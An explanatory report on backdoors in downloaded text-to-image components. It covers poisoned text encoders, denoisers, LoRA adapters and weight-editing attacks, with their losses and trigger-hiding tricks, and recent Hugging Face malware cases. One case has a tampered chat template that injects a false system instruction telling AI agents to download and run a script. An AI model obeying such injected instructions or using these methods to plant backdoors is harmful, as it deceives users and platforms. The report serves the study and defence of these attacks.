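# Backdoors in customized text-to-image models: the threat from downloaded components and the state of defences

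## What is a customized text-to-image model, and what is a backdoor in one?

A text-to-image model is a group of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Much of the research on backdoors in such models uses Stable Diffusion, whose makers put its weights (the numbers set during training) online for anyone to download. Many people who generate pictures at home or build a product on it customize it, either by adding a file that lets it draw a new character or style, or by replacing one of its networks with somebody else's version. Each separately distributed part is a component. An assembled model is the working generator that a user gets by combining components, often from unrelated publishers.

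A backdoor in such a model is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately added and that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger makes the model produce an image the attacker chose, or include something the attacker chose in the image. Otherwise, the model draws what the prompt describes.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Developers train a diffusion network by adding varying amounts of random noise to pictures and having it predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it gradually until a picture is left. "Latent" means that the network works on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion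 v1-5 Model Card*, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. This reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, one forty-eighth as many.

Suppose the prompt is "a cat and a bird". The tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words and replaces each with its index in a fixed dictionary. The text encoder looks up a vector for each index, then passes the vectors through a transformer so that each one reflects its neighbours. The resulting sequence of vectors, called text embeddings, guides the image generation. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each vector has 768 numbers, according to the model settings in ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-unet*, a third-party conversion of the weights.

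Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder and denoiser together, but Stable Diffusion's developers did not. The *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* lists a fixed, pretrained text encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. So even the original model contains a network that another organization made for a different purpose.

The denoiser does most of the computation. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, a network with about 860 million parameters that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. Some later model families use a transformer instead. Generation starts from a grid of random numbers. At each step, the denoiser takes the current grid, the step number and the text embeddings, and predicts the noise in the grid. A small program called the scheduler then removes some of that noise.

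The text gets in through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser, which compute

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where Q (the queries) comes from the half-finished image and K and V (the keys and values) come from the text embeddings, each through its own matrix of learned weights, and d is a scaling constant. Each position in the image compares its query with the key of every token. The softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the matching mixture of values. If a position's query fits the key for "cat", mostly "cat" flows into that position. It is possible to draw these weights as a map, and *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on improving such maps, shows the ones for "cat" and "bird" lying on the parts of the picture where the two animals are. Some backdoor detectors work by looking for maps with an odd shape.

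At each step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and the software combines them using a value β that the user sets: final = without + β · (with − without). A β above one exaggerates the difference between the predictions, and therefore whatever the text embeddings contribute, including anything in them that the user didn't ask for.

After the last step an image decoder turns the 64 by 64 grid into pixels in a single pass.

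These components come in separate folders. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, lists one each for the tokenizer, the text encoder, the U-Net, the autoencoder (which contains the image decoder) and the scheduler. A user can replace one of the networks by replacing its folder.

### Where customization changes the path

The crudest way to customize a text-to-image model is to replace a whole network. *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes developers who change the text encoder so that the model understands another language or the vocabulary of a particular community of artists. Others change the denoiser to get a particular visual style. For example, Waifu Diffusion 1.4 is Stable Diffusion with further training on anime pictures.

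*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) produces a new denoiser by training an existing model further on only three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog. Each photograph is captioned with a rare token followed by the word "dog", and training continues until the model associates the rare token with that dog. Letting every layer change gave the best likenesses but caused what the paper calls language drift, in which the model gradually lost its ability to draw other dogs. To counter this, Ruiz, Li and colleagues added pictures of ordinary dogs, which the model had generated before this training began, to the training data so that the model would retain the general meaning of "dog".

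Textual inversion leaves the networks unchanged. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) add one made-up word to the model's vocabulary and search for a vector to represent it. The search uses the same noise-prediction error as ordinary training but changes only that vector. The user then downloads a single vector, which has 768 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, when Ruiz and colleagues asked people which method had better preserved the subject's appearance, 68 percent chose DreamBooth, 22 percent chose textual inversion, and the rest were undecided.

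The two methods also differ in how far their effects can spread, as *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains. A learned word vector has no effect on a prompt that doesn't contain its word, because the vector never enters the computation. DreamBooth keeps the old dictionary but changes the denoiser, which processes every prompt, so its effects can reach prompts that don't contain the chosen word.

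LoRA sits between these in size. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and people who make images took it over. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds a correction to it:

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. For example, a 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 6,144 entries each, or 12,288 together, which is about 2 percent of the original. A LoRA adapter is a file of such pairs, one for each matrix it corrects, and is useless without the base model.

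A small adapter file can still have a large effect. For an input x, the adapter adds BAx to the output, which is zero whenever Ax is zero. In principle, an adapter can therefore do almost nothing for most inputs but change the output greatly for the few that align with the rows of A. Hu and colleagues also point out that a user can add BA to W in advance, which saves computation, and subtract it later. Someone who republishes the merged matrix also passes on the adapter, but without a separate file that shows it is there. A person who has the original W can still find the change by subtraction.

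ControlNet adds a new kind of input. With it the user supplies a picture, such as an edge map or a stick figure in a pose, and the generated image follows its layout. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, lock the original denoiser and make a trainable copy of 13 of its 25 blocks. For a block F with input x, the output becomes

F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

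where c is the processed control picture, F′ is the copy, and Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. At the beginning of training the second term therefore vanishes and the model behaves as before; the control grows in from nothing. Users can apply several ControlNets at once. For a defender the important thing is that a ControlNet opens a second entrance. A trigger can now sit in the control picture, where no inspection of the prompt will find it.

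Jiang and colleagues explain that parts from unrelated publishers work together because the customized text encoders and denoisers in circulation come from the same few originals, and their makers adjusted them without changing the architecture. The shapes must match, so a denoiser that takes vectors of 768 numbers needs a text encoder that produces them. The meanings must also roughly match, so that the direction that stood for "cat" in the original text encoder still does in the customized version. This compatibility doesn't extend across model families. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to Stable Diffusion with a second text encoder and a U-Net three times larger, and an adapter made for the older model can't attach to it because the matrices have different shapes.

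Components from the same model family work well together. Jiang and colleagues put a backdoor into each of three text encoders and three denoisers, then scored the images from all nine pairs with FID, a measure of image quality in which lower is better. The pairs still produced ordinary images from ordinary prompts, with scores from 17.58 to 19.33, compared with 17.12 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

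### What makes something a backdoor

In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) presented their attack, BadDiffusion, as the first study of backdoors in diffusion models, though they mention earlier work that tampered with only a text encoder. They say the attacker needs two properties, utility and specificity. Utility means that the model performs about as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent. Specificity means that the trigger reliably produces the behaviour the attacker designed, called the target.

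Backdoors are hard to notice because the model still works well when the trigger is absent. In the scenario that Chou and colleagues describe, a user downloads a model, generates some images, computes a quality score and accepts the model if the score is as good as the publisher claimed. All of these checks use inputs without the trigger, so a competent attacker's model passes them.

A backdoor is different from malicious code in a model file. Some file formats can carry program code, which runs on the user's computer when the file is loaded and can do whatever other malware does. A backdoor consists of weights, which are used only in the model's usual matrix multiplications, and the harm is in the images the model generates. A virus scanner therefore has no malicious code to detect, and a file format that permits only numbers protects well against malware but doesn't stop a backdoor.

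Data poisoning is one way to implant a backdoor, though people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. An attacker poisons a model by adding altered examples to its training data, such as pictures whose captions contain the trigger and whose content is the target. This suits an attacker who can reach only the data, but someone who publishes a component has more options. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes attackers who manipulate the training objective as well as the data, and Jiang and colleagues cite an attack that edits the weights directly, without training. Screening training data does not protect against that last kind of attack. A later survey, *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), gives two sources for the threat, poisoned datasets and third-party models that already contain a backdoor.

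A user may type a harmful prompt, either requesting something the model's makers tried to prevent or looking for strange wording that gets past a filter. This is usually called a jailbreak. The user is the attacker, and the model is what its publisher says it is. With a backdoor, the attacker altered the model beforehand, and the user is usually the victim, who may set off the trigger without knowing it exists.

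Backdoors are hardest to distinguish from customization itself. Huang and colleagues show that the same training procedure can produce both. A DreamBooth user trains a model on pictures of a dog with a caption that says "dog". Their attack uses pictures that don't match the caption, so that a phrase naming a dog produces a particular backpack. In both cases, a few words gain a strong and specific effect that they lacked in the base model. The difference is that the DreamBooth user wanted the effect and the publisher of an honest component discloses it, but neither fact is recorded in the weights. A tool that flagged every component in which a short phrase has a large effect would flag many honest ones, so screening also requires a description of what the component is supposed to do.

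### What the target can be

The crudest target is a fixed image. The trigger makes the model produce one picture that the attacker chose in advance, regardless of the rest of the prompt. Researchers like this target because success is easy to measure. The drawback for an attacker is that a user who asks for a mountain lake and gets a cartoon will notice.

A backdoor that swaps one object for another is less blatant. In one demonstration by Huang and colleagues, a phrase about a car produces a dog of a particular breed, while the model responds normally to other words. They argue that a more specific substitute does more harm, because a picture of a recognizable politician is more inflammatory than one of an unidentified person. Jiang and colleagues also describe an older attack that can add a small patch to a corner of the picture and leave most of the image unchanged.

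A backdoor that changes an image's style leaves its content intact, so a requested lake still appears, but it looks like a Van Gogh painting. The user may mistake this for random variation in the model's output.

Jiang and colleagues regard inserted advertising and bias as the more practical targets. An everyday word for a product might trigger a picture of that product with one company's branding on it, or the name of a profession might trigger a picture in which everyone who practises it belongs to one ethnic group. They reason that such images influence people more than pictures that don't match the prompt. That seems right to me, except where a mismatch is too obvious, because the picture still answers the prompt and so gives nobody cause to complain.

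### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. A person or a program must judge whether the target appeared, and success rates from different judges are not strictly comparable. For the Van Gogh case, Jiang and colleagues trained an image classifier to make this judgement, and it was more than 98 percent accurate.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a vector, and the score compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the two sets:

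FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt, and higher is better. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero. Papers on backdoors report FID and CLIP score mostly on prompts without the trigger, to show that the tampered model still works, so good values are not evidence that a model is clean.

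SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. It suits the fixed-image target, where the output can be compared with one correct picture, but is of little use for the other targets.

Detectors are measured by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that raise an alarm. F1 combines the two as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), so a detector must do well on both to score well. Plain accuracy would be misleading because triggered prompts are rare. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors on 3,000 prompts, of which 60 contained a trigger, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 98 percent accurate.

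A detector that catches all 60 triggered prompts but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 2,940 would raise 147 false alarms, giving it a precision of 29 percent and an F1 of 0.45. If only three of the 3,000 prompts were triggered, the same detector would catch all three but raise about 150 false alarms, and its precision would drop to 2 percent.

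## Why does building from downloaded parts change the threat?

Someone who assembles an image generator from downloaded components has to trust the publisher of every component, rather than the single publisher of a complete generator, and usually nobody has tested those components together. An attacker can therefore publish one useful file and wait for strangers to add it to their models.

### What the attacker controls and what others can check

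Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such an attacker in detail in *Customization under Fire*. Their attack, PoisonLoRA, hides a backdoor in a LoRA adapter that also does something people want, such as drawing in a popular style. The attacker trains the adapter on consumer hardware and uploads it to a sharing site. The attacker can't alter the base model's training data and doesn't know which base model a user will choose, which other adapters the user will add, or how the site checks uploads. The attacker also can't see users' prompts, and so must choose a trigger by guessing what people will type.

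Even this limited control can be enough. Chen and colleagues prepared an adapter on one customized version of Stable Diffusion and then loaded it into three others. When the prompt contained the trigger, their chosen logo appeared in 94 to 99 percent of the pictures.

The user sees a web page with preview pictures, a description, ratings, a download count and a word that switches on the adapter's advertised effect. Sharing sites call this a "trigger word", but honest adapters have one too, so this report calls it an "activation word". *What Lurks Within?* (2025), a paper on auditing shared models, reports that activation words on the sharing site Civitai are often invented strings that are hard to interpret. A strange activation word is therefore not a sign of a backdoor.

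The victim of a backdoored adapter can be the user or the platform that hosts it. In what Chen and colleagues call concept hijacking, an ordinary word makes the adapter add a company's logo or a phishing link to the picture, which harms the user. In what they call task injection, a secret word makes the adapter produce material that the platform prohibits. The attacker or a paying customer types that word, and the victim is the platform, which is hosting a file it would have banned.

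*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says that the main sharing communities generally have no procedure for finding backdoors in adapters. Chen and colleagues likewise report that Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese sharing site, moderate preview pictures and compare file hashes to catch reposts of existing adapters, but don't inspect the weights for hidden functions.

| Who | What they can examine | What they lack |
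|---|---|---|
| Publisher of an honest component | The component, in the models they tried it with | Other people's combinations |
| Sharing platform | The file, its description and its preview pictures | The model each user will build with it |
| Person who assembles the model | The assembled model, on prompts of their own | The trigger, and the data behind each component |
| Person who receives the pictures | The finished pictures | The components, and often the prompt |

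### How much people share

Most of the files people publish on Civitai can't generate a picture on their own. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items published there between November 2022 and January 2025, of which 94 percent were adapters and 4 percent were complete models. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024), with figures updated to May 2025, reports more than 225,000 small fine-tuning files, 97 percent of them LoRA adapters.

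People apparently train many more LoRA adapters than they publish. Chen and colleagues cite a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, which reported that 868,069 were trained on Civitai each month, about four times as many as the site was hosting in total in 2025. If that figure is right, most of these adapters are never published, so it is a poor measure of how many files an attacker could hide among.

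Researchers still use Stable Diffusion 1.5 for many backdoor experiments, which may limit how far their results apply to the adapters people share. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions and metadata of 63,288 image adapters from one large hosting platform for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 69 percent of the adapters were for FLUX, a newer model family, 18.5 percent were for SDXL, and 4 percent were for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

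Downloads are much more concentrated than uploads. Across Hugging Face as a whole, including language models, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 49.6 percent of all downloads to just 2,875 models. *SwiftDiffusion* (2024), a paper on running image generators efficiently, found the same pattern among ControlNets on a commercial platform. Users requested nearly 150 ControlNets, but 9 to 11 percent of them accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the requests.

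This concentration helps an attacker whose file becomes popular. Lyu and colleagues say that a single successful adapter can collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads. The concentration also helps defenders, because carefully examining about 15 ControlNets would have covered nearly all ControlNet use on the platform in *SwiftDiffusion*. Examining the adapters would take more work, since users of that platform requested about 14,500 of them.

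Users normally combine several components. The average request on that platform loaded one ControlNet and one LoRA adapter on top of the base model, so an ordinary picture could depend on files from three publishers. Chen and colleagues add that people commonly merge several adapters to combine their effects, then upload the result as a new adapter.

### How this differs from a backdoor in a complete model

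A malicious adapter is easier to spread than a compromised base model. Lyu and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on image generators required the victim to download such a model, which is a large file. Adapters are usually between 2 and 200 megabytes, according to Chen and colleagues, and people try new ones more casually. Preparing a malicious one also takes little computing time. In their tests, a logo or phishing backdoor took 17 to 25 minutes, compared with about five minutes for training an ordinary adapter, and the secret-word version took 17 seconds because it modified an existing adapter directly. If an attacker's first upload attracts nobody, they can easily publish another.

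Attracting users may not be hard either. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker would offer a free imitation of a popular paid adapter. In a pilot, look-alikes of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. The researchers kept their poisoned uploads private, so the pilot is evidence that an unknown publisher's copy can find users quickly, but not that people downloaded a poisoned one.

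The number of publishers a user must trust also grows with each component. Suppose each publisher has a probability p of being malicious, independently of the others. With n publishers, the probability that at least one is malicious is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, a complete model from one publisher has a 0.1 percent risk, and a model with components from five publishers has a risk of about 0.5 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows p. The risk also varies by publisher, and a famous laboratory is surely safer than an anonymous account created last week. Counting files can also understate the risk, because a merged adapter contains the work of everyone whose adapters went into it, and merging doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Chen and colleagues merged poisoned adapters with harmless ones five times in a row, and the backdoors still worked in all 100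 test pictures for each setting.

Building from downloaded parts also makes testing harder. The developer of a complete model can test exactly what users will run, although a malicious developer won't. The publisher of a component can't, because there are far too many possible combinations to test them all. An adapter's maker has tried it with a few base models, and the platform has seen some preview pictures. A backdoor divided between two components can pass every test of either one alone. The person who assembles the model could test the whole thing, but typically generates a few pictures and stops if they look good.

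It's also harder to tell who is responsible for a bad picture. If a complete model inserts advertising, its publisher built every part that could have done it. With an assembled model, each publisher can blame another, and the person who uploaded the backdoored file may be an honest hobbyist who merged in someone else's adapter. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker could also dismiss an unwanted logo as a random artifact. That excuse would be plausible for a single picture, because clean adapters put the same logo into about 4 percent of their pictures from prompts with the trigger. The poisoned adapters did so in 91 to 96 percent, which is clearly not chance, but showing this takes dozens of pictures and a clean adapter for comparison. Only the person who assembled the model has a connection to every component, and that person probably knows the least about how any of them was made.

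### Wouldn't the user notice?

Users can delete bad pictures, which is a good answer to backdoors that produce a fixed image and a partial answer to subtler ones. On Civitai, one of Chen and colleagues' logo backdoors also affected prompts without the trigger. The logo appeared in 8 to 24 percent more of the pictures from those prompts than with the clean adapter, depending on the scheduler. Someone who used that adapter every day would probably notice a pattern and might remove the adapter.

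A user has little reason to delete a picture with advertising in it if the picture still shows what the prompt described. Bias is even harder to spot, because each picture can be acceptable on its own, and only someone who compares many of them will find the problem.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to choose between pictures from clean and poisoned adapters. People picked the poisoned adapter's picture 40 to 60 percent of the time, as one would expect if the two were equally good. A poisoned adapter can therefore compete for downloads. But the prompts didn't contain the attacker's trigger, so the comparison didn't test whether people overlook a logo they didn't ask for.

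In many commercial settings, hardly anyone checks the generated images. Jiang and colleagues describe a developer who builds a pipeline for commercial images from a downloaded text encoder and denoiser. A shop might use such a pipeline to make backgrounds for 10,000 products and inspect only 50. Some systems also choose the components automatically. *AutoLoRA* (2025) proposes one that reads the prompt, retrieves suitable adapters from a public collection and fuses them. A user wouldn't know which publishers had contributed to a picture, and an attacker would only have to create an adapter that the retrieval system tends to select.

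### Wouldn't the victim have to type the trigger?

The victim has to type the trigger, and would almost never type a rare one, so an attacker who wants to reach ordinary users will choose ordinary words. Lyu and colleagues combine a common adjective with the activation word that the adapter's page tells every user to type. Chen and colleagues' concept hijacking also relies on people using the adapter as advertised. With one of their adapters, the phishing backdoor worked in 98 percent of pictures when the prompt contained both the activation word and the trigger, but in only 11 percent when the activation word was missing.

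A small test will probably miss a trigger that still reaches many users. Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 prompts that people use with a certain adapter. A reviewer who tries 20 typical prompts has about a 2 percent chance of including it. If users generate 100,000 pictures with the adapter, about 100 of their prompts will contain it. A more common trigger would reach more people, but reviewers would also be more likely to find it.

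Some attackers don't need ordinary users to type the trigger. In task injection, the attacker wants a rare trigger in order to control who can use the hidden function, and perhaps to sell access to it. Jiang and colleagues say their attack is also designed for controlled rather than frequent activation. One of their triggers replaces a letter with an almost identical one from another alphabet. Few people would type that by accident, though they might paste it in with a prompt somebody else wrote.

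### Doesn't ordinary malware pay better?

Building from downloaded parts clearly gives thieves an opportunity, and the attacks on Hugging Face in 2026 are consistent with that. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer (2026), in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, reported a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. OpenAI had released the real model in April to find and remove personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The imitation copied the real model's description almost word for word but told users to run a script, which on Windows computers downloaded a program that steals passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer also found six other repositories with nearly the same malicious script.

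The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository, but the case is relevant to image components too, because people also choose adapters by their download counts.

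A second case came to light in November. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that a security researcher named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. They contained language models in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. In the campaign that Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers had added a trojan to the end of the model file, after the weights, where the programs that run such models don't read. They had also edited the chat template, the text that determines how a conversation is presented to the model, so that each answer began with a command. Chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the command, which installed the trojan.

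*免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), an article in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, reports that the attackers made that edit on 26 November, after the models had attracted users. Hugging Face took the five repositories down on 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. Three contained no trojan and were aimed at AI agents, programs that can operate a computer for their user. When a user's message contained certain words, the edited template inserted a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. This comes close to a backdoor, since it has a trigger and a target, but anyone can open the template and read the rule, whereas an image backdoor is spread through millions of numbers.

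A much larger campaign took place at the end of November. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages that led visitors through a series of links to a password stealer disguised as a cheating tool for a game. The attackers used Hugging Face mainly as a trusted address, and the fraud didn't depend on a working model.

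Attackers have an obvious reason to use malware that steals credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* (2026) cites data from the security company KELA that trace at least 347 million stolen credentials to about 3.9 million infected computers, or roughly 90 per computer. An image backdoor can't read a password file. It could put a phishing link in a picture, as Chen and colleagues demonstrated, but the victim would still have to follow the link.

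The threat from image backdoors comes mostly from people who want something other than infected computers. Lyu and colleagues name commercial advertising, political propaganda and extremist material as possible targets. An infected computer is of little use to someone who wants to put a brand or a politician in front of many people, but a popular adapter could keep doing that for months. Task injection offers the clearest way to make money, since the attacker could sell the secret word. Chen and colleagues describe these incentives as plausible and don't claim to have found anyone acting on them.

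### Has anyone used an image backdoor against the public?

None of the incidents above involved a backdoor in an image model, and the research discussed here includes no confirmed incident of that kind. Chen and colleagues came closest to a field trial when they uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and Liblib. Both sites accepted the adapters, and the backdoors worked in the sites' image generation services. The researchers kept the adapters private and deleted them afterwards, so no member of the public used them. They didn't test whether the sites would have caught the adapters in a later scan or after user complaints. When they reported the problem, both companies acknowledged it but gave no detailed plans for fixing it.

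Africa and colleagues searched the training records of real adapters for signs of known backdoor methods. Of the 63,288 adapters in their collection, 13,224 came with a detailed record of how the maker had trained them. One sign was a rare trigger word together with regularization, a technique that preserves the model's normal behaviour when the trigger is absent. Only 22 of the 13,224 adapters, or 0.2 percent, had both.

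Those 22 are not necessarily malicious. DreamBooth uses the same combination, so an honest person who wanted pictures of their dog could leave the same record. The survey could also have missed backdoors. Most adapters come without a detailed record, a publisher can falsify the record, and the attacks by Lyu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues can use ordinary words, which a search for rare words wouldn't find. The low count suggests that obvious backdoors are rare on that platform. It doesn't show how common well-hidden ones are, and nobody else can know either, because the sharing sites don't inspect weights for backdoors.

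## How can a single downloaded component carry a backdoor?

Researchers have put working backdoors into text encoders, denoisers, learned word embeddings, LoRA adapters and ControlNets. A component's function limits what a backdoor in it can do. A backdoored text encoder can give the denoiser the wrong encoding of a prompt but can't generate images itself, whereas a backdoored denoiser can change any part of the picture.

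With almost every component, an attacker who wants ordinary people to set off the backdoor needs a trigger made of ordinary words, which will be close in meaning to many harmless phrases. If the trigger is an adjective followed by "car", the attacker has to change the model's response to that phrase without changing its response to "car" alone. Much of the technical work in these attacks goes into limiting the change to the trigger.

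### Text encoders

A backdoor in a text encoder in effect swaps the user's prompt for another one. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) demonstrated this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Rickrolling the Artist*. When a prompt contains the trigger, their altered encoder produces the text embeddings that the original encoder would have produced for a prompt the attacker chose. The unmodified denoiser then draws what those embeddings describe.

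The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder. One copy, E, stays fixed. The attacker trains the other, Ẽ, to reduce

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

L_utility is the average distance between E(w) and Ẽ(w) over ordinary prompts w, so reducing it keeps the altered encoder close to the original when there is no trigger. L_backdoor is the average distance between E(y) and Ẽ(v*), where y is the attacker's hidden prompt and v* is an ordinary prompt with the trigger inserted. Reducing it moves the encoding of every triggered prompt towards that of the hidden prompt. The number β sets the balance between the two losses.

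This procedure requires the clean encoder, which is public, and a collection of ordinary sentences, but no images. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model in which a victim will use the encoder. Adding one backdoor took less than two minutes.

The hidden prompt can replace everything the user typed, or it can add a single attribute. With an attribute backdoor, the picture keeps its content but might turn black and white, or everyone in it might share a characteristic that the user didn't mention.

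Struppek and colleagues measured how closely the triggered embeddings and pictures matched the hidden prompts, rather than an attack success rate, because they considered success in image generation too much a matter of degree. A single encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger, and its pictures still matched the hidden prompts. Backdoors that replaced the whole prompt weakened one another somewhat as their number grew, while attribute backdoors kept about the same strength. In *EvilEdit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) later repeated the attack with one trigger and measured a success rate of 98.4 percent.

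The main limit is that the attacker doesn't control the denoiser. A hidden prompt for something the denoiser can't draw has no useful effect, so a developer who filters a subject out of the denoiser's training data also blocks backdoors that aim at it. A text encoder is also poorly suited to placing exact pixels in an exact spot. Some attempts occasionally failed because parts of the user's own prompt survived in the picture, and attribute backdoors had trouble changing celebrities' appearance.

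A poisoned text encoder can also do damage outside image generation. Struppek and colleagues put the encoder with 32 backdoors, unchanged, into an image search system, and searches containing a trigger returned pictures close to the hidden prompts.

Many of the triggers were lookalike letters from other alphabets. A malicious tool that offers to improve people's prompts could insert them. Software can easily scan for foreign letters, but the attack also works with emojis, acronyms and ordinary words, which such a scan would miss.

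The same technique can also help keep out unwanted content. An encoder's owner can choose words for that content as the triggers and an empty text as the target, so that the encoder drops those words from the request. Related words can still produce the content.

### Denoisers

Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, attacked the denoiser. Their method, BadT2I, has three versions. The first puts a fixed patch in a corner of the picture, the second replaces one kind of object with another, and the third changes the style.

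For the object version, suppose the attacker wants cats to appear in place of dogs. The attacker takes captioned pictures of cats, changes "cat" to "dog" in each caption and adds the trigger. A frozen copy of the clean denoiser receives the same noisy picture with the original caption. Training then reduces

‖ε(z, t, c*) − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise prediction of the denoiser under attack, ε̂ is that of the frozen copy, z is the noisy picture and t is the step. The embeddings c* come from the altered caption and c from the original one. Training therefore makes the attacked denoiser respond to a triggered request for a dog as the frozen copy responds to a request for a cat. The style version uses the same formula with a caption that names the style, and the patch version is trained directly on pictures that contain the patch. All three versions add a term that keeps predictions for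 ordinary prompts close to those of the frozen copy.

A user who keeps the original text encoder and downloads only a new denoiser can still receive the whole BadT2I backdoor. In Zhai and colleagues' equations for the attack, every term trains the predictions of the denoiser, a U-Net, and the text encoder only supplies embeddings. Wang and colleagues count 860 million altered parameters, which is the size of the U-Net alone. Jiang and colleagues, in their paper on combinational backdoors, describe BadT2I as training both components, but their own cost comparison lists only the denoiser.

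BadT2I was better at patches than at changing what a picture shows:

| Target | Attack success rate | Quality on ordinary prompts (FID; clean model 12.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in a corner | 88.5–98.8% | 13.00–13.44 |
| Different object | 65.8–73.0% | 12.75–12.95 |
| Different style | 60.1–75.7% | 13.16–13.25 |

Zhai and colleagues measured success with image classifiers they had trained. The classifiers were more than 95 percent accurate for patches and styles and more than 90 percent accurate for objects, so misjudged pictures can't account for most of the gap. A single denoiser could also carry patch, object and style backdoors at once, with success rates of 98.1, 61.8 and 72.9 percent respectively.

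The object backdoor also worked on related words. When a prompt containing the trigger asked for a puppy, a denoiser trained to replace dogs with cats produced a kitten, although the word "puppy" had not occurred in the training. The substitution was linked to the meaning of "dog" rather than to the exact word, which makes it more useful to an attacker.

When Zhai and colleagues used a short phrase of common words as the trigger, the patch appeared even if a prompt contained only some of the words, which would have exposed the backdoor. They fixed this by including fragments of the phrase among the ordinary prompts during training. Afterwards, only the full phrase at the start of the prompt produced the patch.

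#### Editing the weights without training

EvilEdit, the attack by Wang and colleagues, needs neither pictures nor training. It changes the cross-attention matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values. Let W be one of these matrices, c the vector for the trigger and a the vector for the target. The attacker looks for a new matrix W* that minimizes

‖W*c − Wa‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

The first term makes the trigger produce the keys and values that belong to the target. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and λ sets how strongly. This problem has an exact solution, which for a single trigger vector can be rearranged as

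W* = W + W(a − c)cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²)

For any other vector x, the edit adds W(a − c) multiplied by a number proportional to cᵀx, the overlap between x and the trigger. A word unrelated to the trigger therefore hardly changes, while a similar word moves part of the way towards the target. When the trigger was an adjective plus "cat", "cat" alone sometimes produced the target too. Wang and colleagues therefore added terms that preserve each separate word of the phrase, after which "cat" alone produced cats again.

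The edit changes only 2.2 percent of the denoiser's parameters and takes about one second. In a test with 1,000 pictures from one short prompt, an image classifier recognized the target every time. FID on ordinary prompts rose from 16.16 to 16.29. Five backdoors in one denoiser still had a success rate of 99.5 percent, but each added backdoor moved the model's ordinary pictures further from those of the clean model. Wang and colleagues expect that enough backdoors would make the model unusable.

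An attacker can also aim for something hard to describe in words, such as a particular object in a photograph. The attacker first uses textual inversion to find a vector for the object, then uses that vector as the backdoor's target.

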